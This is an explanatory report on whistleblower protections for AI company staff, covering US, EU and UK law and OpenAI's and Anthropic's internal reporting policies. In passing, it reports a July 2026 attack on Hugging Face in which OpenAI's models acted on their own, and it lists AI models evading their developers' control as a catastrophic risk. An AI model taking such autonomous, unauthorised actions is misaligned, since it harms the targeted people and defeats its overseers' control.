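Employees at AI companies sign broad confidentiality agreements, but parts of them may be unenforceable. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding reports to the SEC of possible securities violations, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. California's section 1102.5 bars employers from adopting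 rules that stop staff from reporting suspected violations to a government agency or to a manager.

Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. *Who is a "Whistleblower"?*, a California regulator's guide, states that state law does not protect private-sector employees whose disclosures reveal a trade secret. This should rarely matter for a report to a manager who already knows the secret, but it could matter if an engineer describes an unreleased design in a channel where some readers do not have clearance.

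The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly fills this gap. It gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. An engineer could therefore show her lawyer an evaluation report that contains secret test methods. But the immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files she had no right to open. She may not need immunity if she can explain the danger without revealing the methods. Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding that a model is dangerous is not necessarily a trade secret.

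The law also limits severance agreements. Since 2022, California has barred employers from using them to stop former staff from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and the National Labor Relations Board restricts terms that waive Section 7 rights. These rules may not protect a former employee who publicly discusses a danger that breaks no law.

A company can often require its staff to take disputes to private arbitration, where the safety concern and the evidence may never become public. Sarbanes-Oxley voids such agreements for claims under the Act, but claims under section 1102.5 have no equally reliable exemption. On 10 November 2026, a federal appeals court let eight former SpaceX engineers keep their case in open court despite the arbitration agreements they had signed, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks Win Right*. SpaceX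 had fired them after they circulated a letter criticising Musk's sexual posts. The company denies their allegations, according to UNN's *Harassment, sexist remarks and unlawful dismissal* (2026). The engineers were able to stay in court because of a 2022 law on sexual harassment cases, which would not help someone whose complaint was only about AI safety.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

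In July 2024 employees complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. According to Wilson and colleagues, the complaint mainly alleged that the non-disparagement clauses were onerous, that staff had to waive the rewards Congress intended for whistleblowers, and that they needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. If OpenAI did require that consent, the requirement would be hard to reconcile with Rule 21F-17, because an employee who must ask permission to contact the SEC has to tell her employer that she plans to.

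The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025. By then, OpenAI had stated that it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement. Wilson and colleagues objected that this statement did not clearly rule out punishing people who made them, and that it did not seem to cover disclosures to Congress. OpenAI's current reporting policy does forbid retaliation.

Rule 21F-17 protects only the right to report possible securities violations to the SEC. Even if the SEC had upheld every allegation, the rule would not have let a former researcher tell a newspaper that OpenAI was taking a dangerous but legal risk. The non-disparagement clause restricted that kind of criticism most, and former staff regained the freedom to make it only because OpenAI backed down under public pressure.

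## What do the AI-specific laws and European law add?

California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken the law. It also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking a framework becomes a legal violation that any employee there can report. European and British laws protect more kinds of worker and sometimes let them go to the press, but they offer little protection to staff in San Francisco.

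### What employees can report under SB 53

Governor Newsom approved California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

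*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count is probably out of date. xAI likely counts as large too, because SpaceX owns it and the revenue test includes affiliates. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so employees may not know whether the law covers their employer.

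The employee section protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe one of two things: that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. According to the definitions on FindLaw, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

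1. gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

A warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon fits this definition well. A warning that someone has weakened the filter against writing attack code may not, because a hacker would direct the resulting attack, and LawAI notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by humans, however much damage they do. The definition also excludes hundreds of deaths that a model causes in separate incidents.

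The damage threshold is high as well. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the kind of conduct the law covers, because OpenAI's models acted on their own. But to meet the threshold, an employee who had warned of the attack beforehand would have needed grounds to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. She could have argued that models able to break into one company might do far worse at another. If she had foreseen only a break-in at an AI company, that would probably not have been enough.

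She would not have had to wait for the harm to happen, because the law lets covered employees report a danger before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the law in December 2025, reported that it mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt. That seems to confuse two definitions. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but the law uses that term to decide which employees it covers, not what they may report.

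The transparency rules may be more useful to employees, because showing that a company broke one doesn't require estimating deaths. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and none may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer at OpenAI who notices that the company has skipped an evaluation promised in its framework can now report a suspected breach of California law, which she probably could not have done in 2024. The company can still drop the evaluation by changing its framework, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

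### An evaluator, an engineer and a contractor

SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Suppose three people at OpenAI see the same test result, suggesting that a model could help someone grow a pathogen. One is a safety evaluator, one is an engineer on another team, and one is a contractor hired to attack the model and find weaknesses.

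The evaluator almost certainly qualifies, so she can report the danger whether or not it breaks a law.

Whether the engineer is covered depends on her duties and on how courts read the definition. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include anyone working on information security, because one kind of critical safety incident is a theft of model weights that causes a loss of property. A narrow reading might include only the safety team, or part of it. If a court decides that the engineer is not covered, she can still report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5, the general statute, which protects all employees who report violations, but neither law protects her if she reports only that the model is dangerous.

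Neither law protects the contractor unless he can persuade a court that he is really an employee. The same goes for staff of outside organisations that evaluate models. This gap is serious because developers often use outsiders for the tests that would reveal a catastrophic risk.

### Who may receive the report

According to the text on FindLaw, a covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. As under section 1102.5, a Slack post that her manager reads could count as a report to him. A post in a channel with only other evaluators probably does not count, unless one of them has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can remove most of the doubt by sending her manager the same message directly.

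The list has an odd gap, because a company lawyer or compliance officer may have authority to investigate but no responsibility for critical safety incidents, and so not be a covered employee. If an evaluator emails him about a danger that breaks no law, her email may not be protected. A court would probably protect her if she had used the company's official anonymous channel, since SB 53 requires large developers to provide one.

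Outside the company, she can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that existing law requires the attorney general's office to keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review. LawAI's criticism that the external routes guarantee neither anonymity nor confidentiality is therefore not quite right for the hotline. LawAI also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, even if the danger is imminent.

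### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those whom the report accuses.

A channel like this can work well if a team is hiding a problem from the company's leaders, because the directors will eventually hear of it from someone else. It works much less well if the leaders have already accepted the risk. It can also be too slow. If an employee reports on Monday that a model due for release on Friday has failed a test, the company can legally wait until after the launch to tell the directors. SB 53 also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

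The company also runs the channel that is meant to keep the reporter anonymous, and LawAI observes that SB 53 does not explicitly stop the company from trying to identify her. If only covered employees may use the channel, there are fewer people the reporter could be. The monthly updates also carry some risk, since an employee who checks for them on a work laptop may leave a record of her visits.

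CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), guidance for lawyers, recommends that channels be accessible, confidential and monitored by trained staff. The act, SB 53, requires only a reasonable process. LawAI warns that a company could assign the monitoring to its in-house lawyers, who owe their duties to the company, or to an executive whom an employee might accuse in a report.

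Under SB 53, an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion has used the channel properly, but may have no claim under the law if the company works out who she is and fires her.

### What an employee can win

The two-stage burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5, including the "clear and convincing" standard for the company's explanation.

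A judge can also issue an order before the trial. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the punishment would have a chilling effect by making colleagues afraid to speak up. The order stays in force while the company appeals. Early relief could matter a great deal to someone who has lost her income and her access to the evidence. The company may still discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct, so both sides would argue early on about whether its stated reason is unrelated.

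An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover her lawyers' fees. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, according to LawAI, and up to $1 million for violating SB 53's other rules. A company with revenues above $500 million will worry far more about a private lawsuit and the documents it might expose than about a $10,000 fine.

### Why SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047

The Public Press reports that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. Early drafts of SB 53 were similarly broad. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, narrowed SB 53 in early September 2025, shortly before it passed. The Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to "address opposition concerns".

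Wiener said he could not recall the reasons for the late amendments to SB 53. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Gandhi also said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly.

The worry about trade secrets is a weak reason to leave contractors out altogether. It has some basis, because contractors may work for several competing developers, but SB 53 protects reports only to managers, certain colleagues and government. It would not have protected a contractor who gave secrets to a rival or a newspaper. The veto did not make the change necessary either. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, and the expert panel he then appointed suggested protecting contractors, according to the Public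 Press.

One case against having any special rules comes from *More on SB 53*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, which argues that the whistleblower provisions have serious side effects and that California already had significant general protections. But those general protections do not cover dangers that break no law, a gap that SB 53 partly fills.

### Other states

New York's RAISE Act contains no protections for employees, although the bill included them in May 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets rules for developers but does not mention retaliation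 or give individuals a right to sue. It leaves rights under other laws intact.

New York workers may still be better protected than Californians, because New York's general whistleblower law also covers dangers to the public when no law is broken. Since a 2021 reform, workers have needed only a reasonable belief in the danger, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021). The reform also extended protection to former employees and independent contractors (Bloomberg Law, *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors*, 2021). If the contractor with the pathogen result worked in New York, he would probably have a claim without having to predict 50 deaths.

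Two other states, Connecticut and Illinois, have passed protections modelled on California's. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers the same group of employees as California's law. Illinois bans retaliation against covered employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of its act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives the Illinois starting dates.

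| State | Employee protections begin | Anonymous channel at large developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | Required, with monthly updates | Employees can sue; fines of up to $10,000 |
| Connecticut | 1 October 2026 | Required by 1 January 2027, with "reasonable" updates | Attorney general; penalties of up to $1,000 per violation |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | Required | Attorney general only |
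| New York | None in the RAISE Act | Not required | Employees can sue under the general law |

Connecticut's law forbids a developer to have any rule, policy or contract that lets managers retaliate against someone who reports a catastrophic risk. Hardly any company would put such a rule in writing, and one that fired someone for reporting a risk could argue that it had no such policy. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from CBIA, the state's main business lobby, describes the provision as a ban on retaliation itself, and a court may well agree. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also omits a model that evades human control, unless the model then commits a cyberattack or a serious crime or helps with a weapon.

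### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers breaches of EU law in many fields, and each member state implements it through its own legislation. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and former staff who learn of a breach through their work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report. LawAI regrets that California did not do the same, since both partners in Bay Area couples often work in AI.

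A worker must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She then has three routes:

- She can report internally. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it.
- She can report to a public authority, either after an internal report or straight away. The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
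- She can go public if she has already told an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. She can also do so if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing.

The Directive is stricter than SB 53 about keeping a reporter's identity secret. Only the staff authorised to handle a report may learn who made it, unless she explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case. The rule also covers any detail someone could use to work out her identity. The handlers would break it if they gave the security team enough detail to find her, though it does not expressly forbid a search for the author. Member states may decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. If a company identifies an anonymous reporter,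 she has the same protection as other reporters.

The burden of proof also favours her more than California's does. Once she shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had properly justified grounds for its action. In California, she must first produce evidence that her report contributed to the employer's decision.

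The Directive mainly protects internal reports made through designated channels, so an ordinary Slack post is riskier than using one of those channels. Some national laws may protect a worker who only tells her manager, but she can't be sure of it.

### Article 87 and the AI Office's tool

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Directive to breaches of the Act. Before that, someone reporting a breach had to connect it to a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

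An evaluator, an engineer and a contractor in Dublin could therefore all report a skipped evaluation if they reasonably believed that skipping it broke the Act. The Directive does not cover reports of a danger that involves no breach of EU law, but countries may extend protection to them. Ireland also protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report in any official EU language, anonymously if they wish. The tool encrypts each report and gives the sender a secure inbox, where they can answer questions and follow the report's progress while staying anonymous. Developers have no access to the tool, so it avoids the main weakness of SB 53's internal channel,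 but a company could still identify the sender from a detailed report if the office later put the allegations to it.

An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but she takes a larger risk. European employment protections probably do not apply to her contract. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient, and section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of foreign law alone. She would be safer if she could identify a breach of SB 53 in the same facts and report that to California's attorney general.

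### The UK and Google DeepMind

The UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive, so most of Google DeepMind's London staff depend on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a breach of a legal obligation and a danger to anyone's health or safety. A DeepMind researcher could therefore report a dangerous but lawful model without meeting a casualty threshold. She could also report a breach of the EU's AI Act, since the British law covers breaches of foreign law.

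A UK employee can tell her employer without using any special channel. She can also tell a regulator on an official list, but the UK has no general AI regulator to include on it. Going to the press is harder because she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must show that the disclosure was reasonable. She must also normally have told her employer or a regulator first, or have a good reason for not doing so, but this last condition does not apply if the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious. A credible risk of mass casualties could well qualify.

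The Act also covers agency staff and some contractors, voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, and doesn't cap compensation. But it doesn't require most companies to run a reporting channel or keep a whistleblower's identity secret. An employee who loses her job must also show that her disclosure was the only or main reason, which is a harder test than California's.

British courts look past a false explanation for a dismissal. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), a manager responded to an employee's disclosure by making her look incompetent, and a colleague who believed him then dismissed her for poor performance. The UK Supreme Court held that the real reason was the disclosure. The ruling would help a DeepMind researcher whose manager hid his motive from the person who decided to dismiss her.

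### Use of the new laws in 2026

No lawsuit, fine or ruling under SB 53's employee section appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. Devin Kim cannot rely on the section against xAI, because xAI dismissed him more than three months before it took effect. There also appears to be no public case under Article 87, which had applied for only four months by then.

This doesn't show that nobody is reporting, because California exempts covered employees' reports from its public-records law, according to Counsel Stack, and the AI Office's tool is confidential by design. The first official figures should come from California's attorney general. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, he must produce an annual summary of the reports his office has reviewed, beginning on 1 January 2027. He has to combine and anonymise the information and leave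 out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. With so few companies covered, he may be able to publish little more than a total.

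## What do AI companies' own reporting policies promise?

Two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish reporting policies, and both policies as written go further than the law. OpenAI's applies to contractors as well as employees and covers dangers that break no law. Anthropic's covers breaches of the company's voluntary safety commitments. But each company decides for itself what to do about a report, and employees may not be able to enforce either policy in court.

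### OpenAI's two tracks

Suppose the engineer who noticed the skipped evaluation works at OpenAI and has had no answer in the launch channel. She can escalate it as misconduct or as an AI safety concern, which lead to very different procedures. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

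If an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and passes the report to an investigation team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others, and agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI promises the employee an update within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances. In some types of cases, including retaliation and harassment, it may also contact the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether anyone has punished them.

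If she reports the same facts as a safety concern, the Compliance team reviews them with experts on the subject. They ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which is a different question from whether the decision is safe. They may conclude that the appropriate people have already dealt with the concern. Otherwise they can refer it to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell her when the review ends but sets no deadline, because the two-day and 30-day targets apply only to misconduct reports.

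OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping the two apart. Researchers often disagree in good faith about whether a test is adequate, and they might argue less openly if every objection put a colleague under investigation. But the safety track works badly when the people in charge already know about the danger. If senior leaders knew that the team had skipped the evaluation and launched the model anyway, reviewers could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision. Referring the matter to the Safety Advisory Group might not help either, because OpenAI's leaders can override the group. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and recommends removing that power.

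The engineer should therefore consider how she labels her report. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it counts intentional violations of its safety policies and any violation of AI safety law as misconduct. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, skipping a required evaluation could be both a safety concern and misconduct. If she wants an investigation, she should report a suspected breach of the law and name the requirement. If the framework never required the evaluation, she can probably report the omission only as a safety concern.

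### Where OpenAI's protection stops

OpenAI defines retaliation more broadly than most courts would. Its definition includes subtle treatment, such as repeatedly isolating someone who raised a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who sidelines a critic is likely to call it feedback or performance management.

The policy also protects the contractor with the pathogen result, whom SB 53 does not cover. OpenAI asks outside workers to report concerns about misconduct to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees.

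An employee who reports misconduct may also reveal his own. OpenAI lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and a team called Global Security Investigations is among the places it lists for reporting misconduct. Suppose an engineer learned from a colleague on Signal that someone had weakened a safeguard. If he reports it to that team and an investigator asks how he knows, an honest answer exposes him and his colleague to discipline. The policy offers no amnesty for breaches revealed this way. He might prefer to report to Compliance, but it could still assign the case to Security.

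OpenAI promises to protect good-faith reports to regulators, law enforcement and legislators such as members of Congress, but makes no such promise for reports to journalists or independent safety groups such as METR. In an appendix for staff in the EU, OpenAI acknowledges that the Whistleblower Directive gives limited protection for going public, but it makes no similar statement to staff in California.

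OpenAI has described this protection in broader terms elsewhere. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they protected disclosures to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI answered "Full", but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) then gave the company ten out of ten for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. In July 2026 the institute lowered this to five, a score that better reflects the policy.

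### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic first published the reporting policy in December 2025 but had not published its policies on other kinds of misconduct, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. In that first version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, and reports about him went to Anthropic's president.

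Anthropic introduced a revised policy internally in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March. It added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach. This should help employees who are unsure whether something is a breach, but the policy does not count these informal conversations as reports. An engineer could mention a skipped evaluation, hear that someone will look into it, and wrongly believe that she has started the reporting procedure. She can check by asking whether the company has recorded a report. A remark to her manager may still be protected under California's general whistleblower statute.

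The policy guarantees anonymity only in the hotline tool, supplied by an outside company, NAVEX. On its transparency page, Anthropic describes two other channels for safety concerns, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting improvements, but calls neither anonymous. An Anthropic employee said of an earlier version of the hotline that staff could access it from a personal device, even after leaving the company, and log in again with a random password to exchange messages.

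Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates, which could alert directors to a series of complaints. But the updates, like SB 53's quarterly reports, could come too late to affect a particular launch.

The policy's biggest limit is that Anthropic can change the rules the policy refers to. The company rewrote the RSP in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute says the new version retreated from earlier commitments to pause development. An employee who believes Anthropic should have paused may now have no breach to report. The reporting policy matches version 3.0 of the RSP, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, so employees need to check their concerns against the current text. OpenAI's safety track doesn't have this problem, because a concern qualifies whether or not the company has broken a written commitment.

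Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, not the RSP, to comply with SB 53. A breach of the RSP alone may therefore break no law, and the company's own promise may be the main protection for someone who reports it. The first version said that Anthropic regards raising such concerns internally as legally protected, but AIWI was not sure which law it meant.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a later version of its reporting policy by early December 2026.

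### Technical and practical anonymity

Companies can buy a hotline that gives employees technical anonymity by hiding their names, devices and internet addresses from the employer. An employee has practical anonymity only if her colleagues can't work out who she is from what she reports, which depends mostly on how many people know the same facts.

OpenAI promises not to see anonymous reporters' metadata and says it can ask them follow-up questions through the Integrity Line without learning who they are. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its policy allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect them.

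Investigating a technical concern can reveal who raised it, even if the report was anonymous. To judge whether a biological-weapons test used the wrong comparison group, for example, OpenAI's Compliance team has to consult people who understand the test, and they are also the people most likely to remember who objected to it. An employee can leave out identifying details, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague.

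A company can reduce the risk by showing its experts the technical question but not the report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had procedures to shield case details where necessary. Its main policy promises only that the company will share information with a limited number of people who need to know it. The EU appendix is stricter because it adopts the Directive's rule on details that could indirectly reveal the reporter's identity.

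The Anthropic employee who described the hotline conceded that if only one person could have written an anonymous report, the company could do little about it beyond promising not to retaliate. That person gains little from anonymity and might do better to sign the report.

### When the company judges a complaint about itself

Companies give the job of receiving reports to people whose other duties may conflict with it. OpenAI's legal team ran the channel under the 2024 policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the same team would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. Because the lawyers' client is the company, they may also be able to keep their discussions of an employee's report confidential, even if she later sues and needs to know what they said.

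OpenAI's 2026 policy gives the central role to Compliance instead. This is an improvement, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds it unclear how independent that team is from the legal department, HR and senior executives. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. If so, those people have considerable power, but employees can't rely on that unless the company puts it in the policy, and OpenAI's policy does not mention it.

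At Anthropic, the officer who receives reports of RSP breaches is also responsible for the RSP, so a serious breach may reflect badly on him even if nobody accuses him. The alternative recipient in the first version was the president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is the chief executive. An employee who thinks the chief executive is ignoring the RSP could reasonably want to report to someone else. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta plans to send every report under a new AI safety procedure to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, among others.

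These companies have a practical reason to involve such people. Someone who doesn't work on frontier models may not be able to tell a serious flaw in a test from a routine compromise, and a safety lead can get a problem fixed the same afternoon. But an executive can advise on a report without deciding how it is handled. Using an outside hotline supplier does not remove the conflict, because the supplier passes on the report and the company still makes the decision.

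Reporting internally also appears to carry more risk of retaliation, based on two SEC figures that AIWI cites. Three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, but people who did so account for 95% of the retaliation cases the agency has documented. If both figures applied to whistleblowers in general, those who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. The true ratio could be quite different because the figures describe different groups. A higher risk is still plausible, since an employer can't punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about. AIWI advises employees with a serious concern to consult their own lawyer before reporting it.

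### What other companies publish

The Future of Life Institute scores reporting policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether a company promises to acknowledge reports within a week. The table shows its overall scores and what outsiders can read.

| Company | What the public can read | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of the RSP | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
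| OpenAI | Full reporting policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | A short statement on reports to government | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | Annual statistics on reports | Not scored | Not scored |

These scores are only a rough guide. Google DeepMind scores higher than OpenAI, even though outsiders can't read DeepMind's policy, because the institute accepts companies' survey answers. In July the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, down from ten the year before, although OpenAI's policy expressly offers it. Small differences between the top three therefore mean little. The gap between them and xAI is more informative, although xAI's score is still based on its 2025 answers.

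Google DeepMind answered that it had a public policy and pointed to Google's code of conduct. The code lists where to raise a concern, forbids retaliation, and covers outside workers too. Google DeepMind also told the institute that its policies covered safety concerns, including loss of control over a model, even when no rule has been broken. Employees can presumably check this on the company's internal site, but job candidates can't.

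Meta's score rose most. It has a whistleblower policy, which it shares with the people covered but not the public, and it is writing the new procedure for AI risks, which will let staff report catastrophic dangers and breaches of Meta's safety framework, anonymously if they wish. But the institute says Meta's conduct undermines its policies. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

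xAI has said publicly that its staff may warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In its survey answers, it said its policy covered violations of law but did not select safety concerns that break no rule. An engineer who made warnings like Devin Kim's about Grok might therefore fall outside the company's policy as well as the statute.

Unlike the others, Microsoft publishes yearly whistleblowing statistics. But company-wide totals may reveal little about AI safety, and they would not include the emails that Microsoft delayed in 2025.

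### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies, lawyers and academics. Its open call, *AI Companies*, asks companies to publish at least the full policy, including who handles reports, how long that takes and how to appeal. Ideally they would also publish results, such as how many reports they received, how many of the people who reported later left, and whether those people were satisfied. No frontier developer in the institute's comparison has published such results.

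AIWI's strongest argument is that many employees do not know or trust the reporting systems they are supposed to use. In its anonymous survey of AI insiders, one respondent wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, employees could attract attention just by finding out how to report. A public policy would let them read the rules without their managers knowing.

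Publishing a reporting policy does a company little harm, because a description of who receives complaints contains no trade secrets. But it makes broken promises easier to spot, which may partly explain companies' reluctance. One company, which The Information did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, while others were supportive. The Information also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

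The campaign's clearest success came in December 2025, when Anthropic published its reporting policy. AIWI noted that no scandal or regulator had forced the company to act, and that it was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system. AIWI also sent OpenAI's leaders a critique of their original three-page policy, and OpenAI replied that it was already revising it. AIWI judged that the 13-page version of January 2026 wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier developer.

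AIWI also found gaps in the policy. It gives employees no stated right to appeal an outcome they disagree with and sets out no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. It also omits several SB 53 requirements, such as monthly updates to the person who reported. OpenAI may do these things in practice, but an employee deciding whether to use the Integrity Line has no way to know.

The most serious gap is enforcement. AIWI warns that a company's policy creates no legal right unless the company clearly intends it to, and that American employment contracts usually leave the employer free to dismiss workers. If OpenAI fired an engineer for reporting a danger that no statute covers, she might have no claim, even though the policy forbids firing her for that. If a statute does cover her report, she could cite in court each step of the policy that the company skipped, as evidence that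 it did not handle her case in the normal way.

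## What happened when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026?

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September 2026, after investigating a leak to the press. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny leaking anything and believe OpenAI punished them for pressing safety concerns and working with outside experts. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. The known facts do show that the law gives little protection to some of the ways safety researchers ordinarily work.

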